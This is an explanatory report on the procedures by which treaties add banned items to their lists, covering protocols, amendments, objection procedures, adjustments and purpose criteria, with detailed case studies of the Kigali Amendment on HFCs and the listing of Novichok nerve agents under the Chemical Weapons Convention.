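# Adding new items to prohibition regimes after they enter into force

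## How a treaty's list of banned things can be changed

A prohibition regime is a treaty or law that bans or restricts something, together with the bodies that run it. Most such regimes work from a list. The Chemical Weapons Convention has three lists of poisons and their ingredients, the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) has lists of industrial gases, and the EU's AI Act has a list of prohibited AI practices. After governments wrote these lists, dangerous things that nobody had named kept appearing. How fast a regime can add them depends partly on rules its drafters settled before anyone knew what would need adding. The same difficulty would face an international agreement on AI red lines, meaning behaviours, uses or capabilities of AI systems that the agreement would prohibit outright.

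A treaty binds only its parties. The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), the general rulebook for agreements between states, defines a party as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. Some treaties also admit bodies such as the EU as parties. Ratification is the formal act by which a state gives its consent internationally. A treaty enters into force when it becomes legally binding, often years after it is signed, because most treaties first need a set number of ratifications. The list of banned items is usually in an annex, also called a schedule, at the back of the treaty. An annex is legally part of the treaty, but drafters can make it easier to change than the main text. Adding an item to it is called listing.

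### What a list adds to a general ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all poisons used as weapons, but it also includes lists of chemicals because a broad ban leaves many practical questions open. Factory managers need to know which chemicals to report, customs officers need names to check against shipping documents, and inspectors need a basis for choosing which plants to visit.

*Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists as a central element of its verification system, the declarations and inspections by which parties check on one another. Schedule 1, the strictest list, holds the most toxic chemicals known to have been used as warfare agents, along with key ingredients for the last stage of making them. Listing an item can impose extensive duties. Under the *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol*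 (2016), which listed a group of refrigerant gases called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), parties must report statistics on the gases, license every import and export of them, including recycled gas, and, from a later date, stop trading them with states outside the arrangement.

A treaty can also list a substance without restricting it. The *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1985), the parent treaty of the Montreal Protocol, has an annex of substances thought to be able to alter the ozone layer. The annex includes water as well as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that later became the main target of controls. Parties had to research the listed substances and exchange information about them, but they did not have to make any cuts.

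Lists go out of date as chemists make new substances and scientists learn that old ones are more harmful than they had thought. A ban also creates a market for unlisted substitutes, which is how HFCs came into wide use. Secrecy can also leave lists out of date. The schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention stayed unchanged from April 1997 to June 2020, as Kelle recounts, although published accounts had long alleged that Soviet scientists had studied nerve agents more toxic than any on Schedule 1.

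### Five ways to extend coverage

Suppose factories begin to sell tarvene, a fictional solvent for cleaning metal parts. Its vapour kills people who breathe enough of it, so an army could fill shells with it. A hundred states belong to a framework convention on poisons and to one existing protocol under it, whose annex lists the restricted poisons but does not include tarvene. On 1 January 2030 a party proposes to restrict tarvene, and on 1 July 2030 the parties meet and approve the proposal.

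This example follows three of the hundred states. The willing state ratifies any new text within a year. The slow state does not object to the restriction but ratifies only on 1 July 2035. The unwilling state makes most of the world's tarvene and never ratifies. The procedures below are copied from real ones, mainly those of the ozone treaties.

#### A new protocol

A framework treaty sets out general duties and leaves the specific limits to later protocols, each of which is a separate treaty. Under the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, the secretariat must send out the text of a proposed protocol at least six months before the meeting that adopts it. Only parties to the convention may join a protocol. Unless the protocol sets another figure, it enters into force on the ninetieth day after the eleventh ratification, and for each party that joins later, on the ninetieth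 day after that party ratifies.

If the eleventh ratification arrives on 1 July 2031, tarvene becomes restricted on 29 September 2031 for the willing state and ten others. The restriction takes effect for the slow state on 29 September 2035. The unwilling state is never bound by the restriction, and it remains a party in good standing to everything it had joined before. Drafters of a new protocol can write whatever duties they like, which is useful for a danger that fits none of the existing rules. Because the threshold is low, the protocol may begin with few members and without the main producer.

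#### An amendment that each state must ratify

A treaty's list of banned things can be changed by amending the treaty. Unless the treaty has its own amendment rules, Article 40 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties applies. Every state that has consented to the treaty must be notified of the proposed amendment and may take part in deciding on it and negotiating it. The amendment binds only the states that join it. A state that stays out remains a party to the original treaty, which still governs its dealings with states that accepted the amendment. Unless it declares otherwise, a state that joins the treaty after the amendment takes effect is a party to the amended version, and also to the original version in its dealings with states that did not accept the amendment.

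Two versions of one treaty can therefore be in force at the same time for years. *Decision IX/1* (2011), from the UN Environment Programme's ozone meetings, recorded that as of 1 November 2011, 196 parties had ratified the Montreal Protocol's London Amendment of 1990, 194 the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992 and 185 the Montreal Amendment of 1997.

The default rules can also delay amendments. An amending agreement follows the rules for a new treaty, so if it has no entry-into-force clause, it takes effect only when every state that negotiated it has consented. Most drafters avoid this by setting a threshold for ratifications. The parties to the ozone treaties first try for consensus. If that fails, they can adopt an amendment to the convention by three-fourths of the votes cast for or against, or to a protocol by two-thirds. The same fraction of all parties must then ratify the amendment, and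 ninety days later it takes effect among those that ratified.

For tarvene, that means 67 ratifications out of 100. If the sixty-seventh arrives on 1 July 2033, the restriction starts on 29 September 2033. The willing state, which ratified two years earlier, has to wait until then. The slow state joins on 29 September 2035, and the unwilling state stays out. The parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed in 1999 to control bromochloromethane, and the amendment entered into force in 2002, according to UNEP's *Handbook for the International Treaties for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (2003), so three years is a realistic pace. Drafters can shorten the wait by requiring fewer ratifications, as they did at Kigali, where twenty sufficed.

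#### An annex change with an objection procedure

Under an objection procedure, a change takes effect unless parties object within a set time. Under the *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer*, the parties adopt an annex change by the same majorities as an amendment, but they do not have to ratify it. The depositary, the official who keeps the treaty's records, notifies all parties, and six months later the change binds every party that has not objected in writing. A party can withdraw its objection at any time.

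If the notice goes out on the day of the meeting, tarvene becomes restricted on 1 January 2031 for both the willing state and the slow state, without either having to act. The procedure's main appeal is that it brings in the slow state on that date, when inaction would otherwise have kept it out until 2035. The unwilling state can stay out by objecting in writing.

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a tougher variant, in which an objection does not exempt the objector but sends the proposal to the full conference of parties, whose decision binds everyone. In 2019, the conference had to discuss two proposals, and vote if necessary, because Russia had objected to a decision on one and Burundi to a decision on the other by the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states (CBW Events 2019). Under this variant, if the next conference meets on 1 July 2031 and approves tarvene's listing with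 the same six-month delay, all three states come under the restriction on 1 January 2032, and the unwilling state gains a year by objecting.

Under both variants, a new item can be listed quickly only if the treaty's duties were written in general terms beforehand. Annexes to the ozone convention may cover only scientific, technical and administrative matters, and an annex change that requires new treaty text has to wait until that text has been through the amendment procedure. If a treaty bans making "any poison in the annex", adding a name to the annex is enough. If each poison has its own article with its own limits, adding a name to the annex imposes no limits until the parties have written an article for it. The Montreal Protocol has the second design, and its parties add substances by amendment.

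#### An adjustment that binds everyone

The Montreal Protocol also has an adjustment procedure, which tightens limits on substances already listed. The parties receive proposals, based on a scientific and technical assessment, six months before they decide. They try for consensus but can vote as a last resort. A proposal then needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority of developing-country parties and a majority of the others. The decision binds all parties six months after the depositary circulates it, with no ratification and no right to object. States have in effect consented in advance by ratifying a treaty that contained this clause.

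Parties can also use adjustments to correct the numbers attached to an entry. For example, many of the older refrigerants in Annex C of the Montreal Protocol have no figure for their warming effect, so they count as zero until the parties add a figure by adjustment.

The adjustment has no effect on tarvene, because tarvene is not on the list. If all hundred parties had accepted a loose cap on it years earlier, a tighter cap adopted by adjustment on 1 July 2030 would bind all of them on 1 January 2031, including a state that had voted against it. That state could still leave the treaty, which under the ozone convention's standard rule takes four years of membership and then a year's notice. If the loose cap had been added by amendment, the tighter cap would bind only the states that ratified that amendment, because the others would have no cap to tighten.

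#### A general-purpose criterion

A general-purpose criterion bans a thing according to why someone holds or uses it. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any chemical that can kill, incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes counts as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. This applies whatever the chemical's origin and whether or not it is on the schedules. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that the drafters chose this wording to cover poisons that chemists might develop in the future.

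An army breaks such a rule as soon as it fills one shell with tarvene, whether or not its state was willing to ban the substance. No proposal, vote or ratification is needed, because the prohibition has bound each state since the treaty entered into force for it, perhaps decades before anyone made tarvene.

A purpose criterion bans a chemical held for use as a weapon but lets factories go on selling the same chemical as a solvent. The criterion by itself creates no duty to declare stocks or admit inspectors, and an accuser has to prove what the holder intended. It would also catch almost no ozone-depleting gas, which does the same damage whatever its owner intended. Where a treaty combines the criterion with a list, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its schedules, officials who work from the list every day may come to treat an unlisted chemical as permitted. Kelle recommended that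 the parties to the Convention consider reaffirming and clarifying the criterion at their 2023 review conference.

The dates for tarvene come out as follows.

| Route | Willing state | Slow state | Unwilling state |
|---|---|---|---|
| New protocol | 29 September 2031 | 29 September 2035 | Never |
| Amendment | 29 September 2033 | 29 September 2035 | Never |
| Annex change, objector exempt | 1 January 2031 | 1 January 2031 | Never, while its objection stands |
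| Annex change, objection forces a conference decision | 1 January 2032 | 1 January 2032 | 1 January 2032 |
| Adjustment | No effect on an unlisted substance; 1 January 2031 if already capped | Same | Same |
| General-purpose criterion | Already covered, as a weapon only | Same | Same |

### Single names and whole families

The procedure for adding an item determines when the listing takes effect and for whom, and the wording of the entry determines what it covers. Some lists name each substance individually. Annex F of the Kigali Amendment, for example, lists eighteen HFCs, and any other HFC is not a controlled substance unless it is an isomer of a listed one (a molecule with the same atoms in a different arrangement). Buyers and customs officers therefore know exactly what is controlled, but manufacturers looking for a way around the controls can also see which substances are not.

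A family listing covers every member of a described class. The entry typically fixes the core of a molecule and lists the groups of atoms that may be attached to it. According to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the convention, where an entry gives two such groups in parentheses, every possible combination counts as listed unless the schedule expressly exempts it. If tarvene has two interchangeable positions and each can hold any of four groups, there are four matching pairs and six mixed ones, so a single entry covers ten chemicals. A list that named only tarvene would leave out the other nine, and adding each would require its own proposal, meeting and waiting period.

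Under the guidelines in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, a structure closely related to that of a Schedule 1 chemical, with comparable properties, is a ground for adding a substance, but the parties still have to add it. Listing a broad family of chemicals can include members that are harmless or useful, and some that nobody has made or tested, so these listings tend to need exemptions. Families are also harder to look up because chemists use a separate registry number for each substance. The OPCW's scientific advisers have warned against relying on those numbers alone to decide what a schedule covers.

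### Bans and phase-downs

A treaty can restrict a listed item without banning it. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to cut CFCs to zero by 1 January 1996, apart from uses that the parties agree are essential and some production for developing countries. For HFCs, the parties chose a phase-down, a stepwise cut to a low level but not to zero. Developed countries end at 15 per cent of their baseline, a level calculated from past use, and developing countries at 20 or 15 per cent. Under similar terms, a state with a baseline of 1,000 tonnes of tarvene could go on using 150 tonnes a year indefinitely.

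The HFC limit also applies to the whole group, weighted by warming effect, so no single gas has to be eliminated. By the amendment's figures, one tonne of HFC-134a uses up as much of a country's allowance as about eleven and a half tonnes of HFC-152a. A country that switches to the weaker gas can use more tonnes and still stay within its limit.

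## HFCs under the Montreal Protocol

Hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) are synthetic gases that carry heat out of refrigerators, air conditioners and cold stores. They do not damage the ozone layer, but weight for weight most of them trap hundreds or thousands of times more heat than carbon dioxide. In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, agreed to cut their production and use. This agreement, the Kigali Amendment, was the Protocol's first listing of chemicals that do not deplete ozone. Two island states had proposed it seven years earlier.

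### Why the gases spread

The Protocol's first targets were chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Ozone-depleting chemicals had been used in thousands of products, from asthma inhalers to shoe soles (Birmpili 2018, *Montreal Protocol at 30*). Many manufacturers first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to ozone. HCFC-22, a common refrigerant, has about an eighteenth of CFC-12's effect. In 1992 the parties put controls on HCFCs too, and manufacturers moved on to HFCs.

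The switch from CFCs to HFCs also helped the climate, per tonne of gas. A gas's global warming potential is the heat that one tonne of it traps over a century, compared with one tonne of carbon dioxide. The Kigali Amendment gives CFC-12 a value of 10,900 and HFC-134a, which replaced it in many uses, a value of 1,430. The parties now count HFCs in CO2-equivalent, calculated by multiplying the tonnes of a gas by its global warming potential.

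The problem was the volume of HFCs in use, which was growing by 10 to 15 per cent a year in 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). At that rate, use doubles every five to seven years. Most of the growth came from HFCs replacing CFCs and HCFCs, and the rest from the rising number of cooling machines. The Secretariat cites a projection that, without the Amendment, yearly HFC emissions would have risen from 1.45 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent in 2020 to 4.26 billion in 2050.

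### Why it took an amendment

HFCs were not on any of the Protocol's lists in 2009, so the parties could not use adjustment, the procedure for tightening existing limits. They had to add the gases by amendment, which is slower and binds only the parties that ratify it.

Adding HFCs required an amendment that states had to ratify, but later meetings can bring the cuts forward without another round of ratifications, because the drafters of the Kigali Amendment extended the adjustment clause to the new article on HFCs. They also required any state that ratified the Amendment to have accepted the previous one, agreed in Beijing in 1999, so that no state could take on the HFC duties without the earlier ones.

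One could fairly question why an ozone treaty covers HFCs, which are greenhouse gases. The Ozone Secretariat bases the legal case on the parent convention of 1985, which obliges parties to protect health and the environment against adverse effects, including changes in the climate that affect the ozone layer. On a strict reading this argument is weak, because HFCs do not deplete ozone. It is stronger in light of the treaty's history, because HFCs had spread as a result of controls that the same states had adopted, and the parties were therefore dealing with a side effect of their own treaty. Once the parties had agreed to widen the treaty, no outside body had the standing to stop them.

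HFCs already fell under the UN climate convention, and Birmpili lists that convention's relation to the Montreal Protocol among the issues that delegates argued over for years. The drafters settled the issue with an article that leaves states' duties under the convention and its Kyoto Protocol intact.

The practical case for regulating HFCs under the Montreal Protocol was stronger than the legal one. The climate agreements deal with emissions, which are hard to measure for HFCs because the gases leak slowly from millions of machines in homes, shops and cars. The Protocol limits production and consumption, and defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. Governments can count these at the factory and the border, and by 2016 most had been doing so for CFCs and HCFCs for years.

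### Seven years of talks

The Federated States of Micronesia and Mauritius made the first proposal to add HFCs to the protocol at the parties' 2009 meeting in Egypt. A year later Micronesia submitted a new text, and the United States, Canada and Mexico submitted another. The meetings of 2012 and 2013 ended without agreement on either, according to *Montreal Protocol MOP 28* (2016), a report on the Kigali meeting by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a news service that covers UN environmental talks.

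In 2014 the parties paused their debate over treaty text and called a workshop on the practical difficulties, above all the performance of substitutes in very hot countries. Delegates listed the problems, grouped them, and looked for solutions before anyone drafted an article. Birmpili wrote that this change of order helped the parties reach an outcome they could all accept. Professional mediators ran some of the workshops, where delegates could try out ideas without committing their governments. In Dubai in November 2015, the parties adopted the Dubai pathway, a roadmap that committed them to work towards an amendment in 2016.

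By July 2016 the parties had four proposals to consider, from North America, the island states, the EU and India. They asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the Protocol's expert body on technology and costs, to compare them. For developed countries, all four would save similar amounts, between 10 and 12.5 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent by 2050. The dispute was over developing countries, whose conversion costs the Protocol's Multilateral Fund would help to pay. The table below gives the panel's estimates, as reported by the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, and the last column is calculated by division.

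| Proposal for developing countries | Emissions avoided by 2050 (billion tonnes CO2-equivalent) | Cost to the Fund (billion US dollars) | Cost per tonne avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 75.9 | 3.4–5.3 | 5–7 cents |
| Island states | 74.9 | 4.6–7.0 | 6–9 cents |
| European Union | 53.3 | 5.6–8.5 | 10–16 cents |
| India | 26.1 | 9.3–14.2 | 36–54 cents |

India's proposal would have avoided about a third as much as North America's, at 2.7 times the cost, probably because a late start gives companies more years to build HFC-based factories that the Fund must then pay to convert. The United States also concluded from the panel's work that early dates bring the highest benefit at the lowest cost.

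Other delegations distrusted the figures. The panel had counted the cost of converting factories but left out project preparation and capacity building. Saudi Arabia, supported by Argentina, Benin, Egypt, the Gambia, Jordan and Kuwait, asked for an estimate of all the costs of conversion. Egypt raised the issue of the burden on developing countries. The United Arab Emirates, which had never drawn on the Fund, said that it could not search on its own for refrigerants suited to its climate.

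The proposers could have passed an amendment without these countries if they had two-thirds of the votes, but in practice the parties did not take votes. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026) reports that a vote would still have been the first in the Protocol's history as late as July 2026. Outvoting India or the Gulf states would also have gained little, because an outvoted country could have declined to ratify. The proposers therefore needed terms that the reluctant countries would accept.

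The parties to the Montreal Protocol added HFCs to the treaty's controlled substances through the Kigali Amendment. They adopted it in Kigali at 6:54 am on Saturday 15 October 2016, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, after a night in which delegates stopped and restarted the final session. Andrew Yatilman, an environment official from Micronesia, said of his country's part, "We came. We labored for years. We conquered" (IGSD, *Highlights Kiglali Amendment*, 2016).

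### What moved the reluctant countries

The clearest concession was a separate schedule for ten developing countries with very hot climates, which started four years behind that of other developing countries. The ten are India, Iran, Iraq, Pakistan and the members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates) (IISD, 2016). Wealthy Gulf states count as developing countries here because the Protocol bases that status on how much ozone-depleting gas a country used per head when it joined. The reasons for the delay were technical as well as political, since some of the available substitutes worked less well in high heat. Hot countries can also claim exemptions for some uses, under criteria that the parties agreed in principle in April 2016.

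The parties created the Multilateral Fund in 1990 to pay the extra costs that developing countries incur in meeting the Protocol's limits, such as refitting a factory for a new refrigerant. Developed countries finance it in three-year rounds. According to Birmpili, contributions to the fund since 1991 had exceeded 3.8 billion dollars by 2018. When governments took on HFC limits, the fund had been paying out for a quarter of a century, whereas many treaties only promise help. A week before the parties adopted the HFC limits, nineteen philanthropic institutions announced another 53 million dollars for energy efficiency projects.

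Substitutes existed for many uses of HFCs, but not all. Domestic refrigerators could run on isobutane and large cold stores on ammonia, and chemical companies were selling hydrofluoroolefins, newer fluorinated gases with much lower global warming potential. The expert panel told delegates in Kigali that asthma inhalers still needed HFCs. A phase-down to 15 or 20 per cent of the baseline left room for such uses, whereas a complete ban would have had to exempt them one by one.

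The Amendment also put pressure on states that might stay out. From 1 January 2033, its parties must stop trading HFCs with states that have not accepted the controls. The ban depended on seventy ratifications, a number long since passed. A country that makes no HFCs will lose its legal supply if it refuses to ratify. Parties have shown that they will use such trade measures. In November 2025, they suspended a party's trading rights under the Protocol for the first time, stopping trade in HCFCs between North Korea and the other parties.

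Industry's part is harder to measure. Birmpili describes companies from developed and developing countries holding talks in parallel with the governments, partly to share the risks of investment. Durwood Zaelke, president of the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD), which promotes fast action on climate, told Mint, for *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026), that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes because they could foresee when the old markets would shrink. Companies that sold in Europe or Japan had a further reason to accept a global rule, since they faced restrictions there with or without Kigali. The EU had passed laws restricting fluorinated gases in 2006 and 2014, and Japan had its own act.

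Birmpili gives most weight to optimism and trust among the delegates. She ran the office that organised the talks, so she is well informed but also inclined to credit the process. The text supports a simpler explanation, that most of the delegates' objections, over heat, cost and missing substitutes, led to specific concessions.

### The reduction steps

Each country's limits are percentages of a baseline, which is its average HFC consumption over three set years plus a share of its HCFC baseline, the older figure from which the Protocol measures cuts in HCFCs. Without the HCFC share, countries that were still replacing HCFCs with HFCs would have started with limits that were too low. The table shows the Kigali Amendment's consumption schedules. Countries that make HFCs have matching limits on production.

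| | Most developed countries | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Most developing countries | Ten hot countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years averaged for HFCs | 2011–2013 | 2011–2013 | 2020–2022 | 2024–2026 |
| Share of HCFC baseline added | 15% | 25% | 65% | 65% |
| Freeze at 100% of baseline | None | None | 2024 | 2028 |
| First cut | To 90% in 2019 | To 95% in 2020 | To 90% in 2029 | To 90% in 2032 |
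| Second cut | To 60% in 2024 | To 65% in 2025 | To 70% in 2035 | To 80% in 2037 |
| Third cut | To 30% in 2029 | To 30% in 2029 | To 50% in 2040 | To 70% in 2042 |
| Fourth cut | To 20% in 2034 | To 20% in 2034 | None | None |
| Final level | 15% from 2036 | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

Countries settled some of these boundaries by bargaining. Azerbaijan, for which the Amendment entered into force only in 2026, has asked about following the terms set for the five eastern states. In July 2026, Canada reminded delegates that countries had placed themselves in that group in 2016 without any objective test.

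### One baseline worked through

Take an invented country, one of the "most developing countries" in the table. In 2020–2022 it used on average 1,000 tonnes a year of a common air-conditioning blend, half HFC-32 and half HFC-125. The Amendment gives HFC-32 a warming value of 675 and HFC-125 a value of 3,500, so the calculation runs:

- 500 tonnes of HFC-32 × 675 = 337,500 tonnes of CO2-equivalent
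- 500 tonnes of HFC-125 × 3,500 = 1,750,000 tonnes
- average HFC consumption = 2,087,500 tonnes

Suppose the country's HCFC baseline was 1,000 tonnes of HCFC-22, which has a global warming potential of 1,810. That equals 1,810,000 tonnes of CO2-equivalent, 65 per cent of which is 1,176,500. Adding the two parts gives a baseline of 3,264,000 tonnes. The last two columns below show how much gas the limit allows if the country buys only the blend or only HFC-32.

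| Years | Share of baseline | Limit (tonnes CO2-equivalent) | If all of it is the blend (tonnes) | If all of it is HFC-32 (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2028 | 100% | 3,264,000 | 1,564 | 4,836 |
| 2029–2034 | 90% | 2,937,600 | 1,407 | 4,352 |
| 2035–2039 | 70% | 2,284,800 | 1,095 | 3,385 |
| 2040–2044 | 50% | 1,632,000 | 782 | 2,418 |
| 2045 onwards | 20% | 652,800 | 313 | 967 |

The freeze lets this country use 56 per cent more HFCs than it did in 2020–2022, because its baseline includes a share for HCFCs. Its limit does not fall below its 2020–2022 use until 2040. A country with a smaller HCFC baseline would be constrained sooner.

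The country could then meet its limits mostly by switching gases. In 2040 it could still use 1,000 tonnes of refrigerant a year if it moved 323 tonnes of that from the blend to HFC-32. In 2045, when its limit is 80 per cent below baseline, it could still buy 967 tonnes of HFC-32, nearly the tonnage it started with. Propane is not on the list, so it would not count towards the limit. The Amendment forces a change of chemicals much more than a cut in cooling, which helps to explain why countries expecting to buy many more air conditioners could sign it.

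The same arithmetic shows that the ten hot countries won a long delay but almost the same final limit. Suppose an identical country in that group raises its HFC use by 10 per cent a year until its own baseline years, 2024–2026. Its average HFC consumption in those years is about 3.06 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and its baseline is about 4.23 million. In 2040 its limit is 3.39 million tonnes, roughly twice the other country's. From 2047 its limit is 15 per cent of its baseline, about 635,000 tonnes, which is slightly below the other country's.

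Unforeseen events can also distort baselines set in the recent past. Some countries imported unusually little during the Covid-19 pandemic, which overlapped with the baseline years 2020 to 2022, and in 2023 the parties had to take a separate decision on how the pandemic had affected certain baselines.

### Results after ten years

The Amendment had the twenty ratifications it needed more than a year before it entered into force on 1 January 2019. By November 2026, 176 of the Protocol's 198 parties had ratified it, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda*, a report on the campaign to bring in the rest. Each of the earlier amendments has 197 ratifications. The 22 parties yet to ratify include Iran, Iraq and Qatar, three of the ten countries for which the negotiators wrote the late schedule. They also include Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan from the eastern group, as well as Algeria, Ukraine and Jamaica.

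Most parties to the Kigali Amendment have kept to their HFC limits so far. The Ozone Secretariat reported in a July 2026 draft of its anniversary note that all developed countries but one had met their first targets, and that almost all developing countries due to freeze their HFC levels in 2024 had done so. The EU had cut its consumption by 72 per cent from baseline by 2024, well beyond the 40 per cent required. Worldwide production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024.

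The decline so far covers one year and is based on figures that governments report themselves. In developing countries the figures peaked in 2022, before any limit applied to those countries, which the Secretariat calls a significant achievement. The peak may reflect early action, but stockpiling would produce the same curve. For most of these countries, 2022 was the last of the three years that set the baseline, so a government or importer that wanted a generous allowance had a reason to buy heavily until then and less afterwards. The next few years of data should show which explanation is right.

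Estimates of the climate benefit depend on a forecast of what would have happened without the Amendment. The Ozone Secretariat cites more than 80 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent emissions avoided by 2050 and up to 0.5°C less warming by 2100. The UN-backed scientific assessment of ozone depletion puts the avoided warming at 0.3°C to 0.5°C, as The Indian Express reported in *The Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026). Both estimates assume that countries carry out the whole schedule, and most of the cuts in developing countries are still to come.

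### The gap over HFC-23

HFC-23 forms as an unwanted by-product when factories make HCFC-22. Its warming value is 14,800, the highest on the HFC list, so a tonne of it counts as much as 22 tonnes of HFC-32. Limits on consumption do little about a gas that escapes through a factory vent and is never sold, so the drafters wrote a separate duty. Since 2020, each party has had to destroy the HFC-23 from its plants "to the extent practicable", using approved technology, and to report each plant's emissions.

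Scientists can check the reported total independently of the parties by measuring how much HFC-23 is in the air and calculating how much the world must be emitting to account for it. That figure is well above the sum of the national reports. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, acknowledged in *An urgent need to reduce emissions*, its account of the November 2025 meeting, that emissions had come down, but said they were still significantly higher than reported. IISD counted such discrepancies among the meeting's more contentious issues.

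A gap of this kind does not prove cheating. In 2016 the parties heard a report on carbon tetrachloride, an older controlled substance with a similar gap. Researchers had identified sources emitting about 20,000 tonnes a year, while atmospheric measurements implied 35,000 tonnes. Given the margins of error on both figures, the scientists considered the two reconciled. Unreported leaks or badly run destruction equipment could likewise explain part of the HFC-23 gap. Nobody can say how much, because a global total does not show which country the gas came from. Tracing it requires monitoring stations near the plants, and experts advising the parties have identified ten possible sites in five regions. In July 2026 India and Saudi Arabia insisted that hosting a station must be voluntary and that stations must not be used for enforcement.

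The parties discussed HFC-23 and the monitoring network again when they returned to Kigali from 2 to 7 November 2026. They encouraged countries to share HFC-23 measurements voluntarily and asked their scientific panel for more analysis. They could not agree on arrangements for the network's host countries, and the Ozone Secretariat reported that they adopted no decision on the network.

### The smaller Fund

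The largest dispute in Kigali was over money. The Ozone Secretariat confirmed that the parties agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–2029, made up of $360 million in new contributions and $335 million left over from earlier rounds. The total for 2024–2026 was a record $965 million. The expert panel had estimated the need for 2027–2029 at $1.23 billion to $1.69 billion, according to allAfrica, so the parties provided roughly half of it.

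The fall of 28 per cent slightly overstates the change in what donors pay in. About half of the 965 million was also carried over, leaving some 480 million in new money, so new contributions have dropped by about a quarter. The drop comes as developing countries must finish phasing out HCFCs by 2030 while their HFC limits begin to tighten.

Donors had an argument for paying less. The United States said repeatedly in 2025 that the last round had been too large and that the Fund's committee would probably approve little more than half of it. The 335 million left over gives this some support. Donors also objected that the panel based its estimates on the maximum countries were allowed to consume, though many consumed less. Recipients replied that the estimates left out real costs. Small countries, for example, have to train customs officers and technicians however little gas they import. The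 Fund appears to have been slow to spend, but this evidence does not show whether countries needed less money or were not ready to use it. By October 2026 the Fund had approved first-stage HFC plans for 91 countries, worth a total of 174.5 million dollars.

The sum also matters for future listings. Developing countries accepted HFC limits in 2016 partly because the Fund would pay. If they come to doubt that it will, they will have less reason to accept limits on other substances.

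### Candidates still off the list

Unlike HFCs, nitrous oxide depletes ozone, and the Protocol's parent convention of 1985 names it among the substances thought to affect the ozone layer. The legal objection that HFCs were outside the treaty's subject therefore does not apply to it. In July 2026 Lesotho called nitrous oxide the last ozone-depleting substance that the Protocol does not control and asked only that the expert panels assess it. Lesotho then withdrew the request, saying that the African countries needed to consult further, and hoped to bring it back at a later meeting.

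Bahrain, supported by Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Lebanon, Syria and Turkmenistan, had already objected that agriculture was one of the main uses of nitrous oxide, that many developing economies depended on farming, and that other conventions were better suited to the issue. Russia had denied any link between nitrous oxide and atmospheric ozone, contradicting decades of atmospheric chemistry and the 1985 annex. Switzerland, the EU, the United Kingdom and South Africa welcomed future talks.

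Bahrain's point about farming is the most serious one, because much of the nitrous oxide that people cause comes from soil, where microbes produce it from fertiliser and manure. Nobody manufactures or ships that gas, so there are no imports or exports to license, and a limit would have to regulate how farmers grow food. The Swiss delegation noted that industrial uses could fall within the Protocol. Chemical plants also release nitrous oxide as a by-product. The duty to destroy HFC-23 is a model for controlling those emissions, though it would be just as difficult to check what the plants report.

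Very short-lived substances, some of which are common industrial solvents, typically break down in the air within about six months. In the Protocol's early years, scientists expected little of this material to reach the ozone layer, but enough does to worry them now. The amount depends on where and when it escapes, because strong upward air currents in the tropics can lift it quickly. That makes it hard to give each substance the single ozone-depletion value that the Protocol's lists use. Many factories also use such chemicals as ingredients for other products, so restrictions would affect a wide range of manufacturing.

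So far the parties have only asked for information. In 2024 they asked their expert panels for an update on the most heavily used of these substances. At the November 2026 meeting, a group of civil society organisations led by the Kenyan Centre for Environment Justice and Development called for action on them and on nitrous oxide, as KBC reported in *Civil society calls for increased funding to implement Kigali Amendment*. Governments that oppose new listings say that implementing the Kigali Amendment already takes up their staff and money. Bahrain told the July meeting that any new commitment could put that work at risk.

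## Novichok nerve agents under the Chemical Weapons Convention

Novichok agents are nerve poisons that Soviet scientists developed during the Cold War. They block an enzyme the body needs to control its muscles, and untreated victims can suffocate. In November 2019 the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention added several of them to Schedule 1, the treaty's strictest list. This was the first change to any of the schedules, and it came nearly 21 months after someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok agent in the English city of Salisbury.

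### What the listing added to the ban

Novichok weapons were illegal from the day the Convention entered into force, unlike HFCs, which were legal to make and sell until governments limited them. Article I, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *CWC Text Excerpts*, commits each party never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or keep chemical weapons. The OPCW's scientific advisers took the view in their *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology* (2012) that the general-purpose criterion, which depends on the holder's intent, brought every candidate chemical under this ban.

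The Chemical Weapons Convention's ban on using chemical weapons and its duty to declare them apply whether or not the chemicals are listed in its schedules. Britain relied on this in March 2018, when the agent used in Salisbury was not on any schedule. It told the OPCW's Executive Council that Russia was "highly likely" to be implicated in chemical weapons use, either deliberately or by losing control of its materials. It also accused Russia of failing for years to declare weapons programmes dating from the 1970s.

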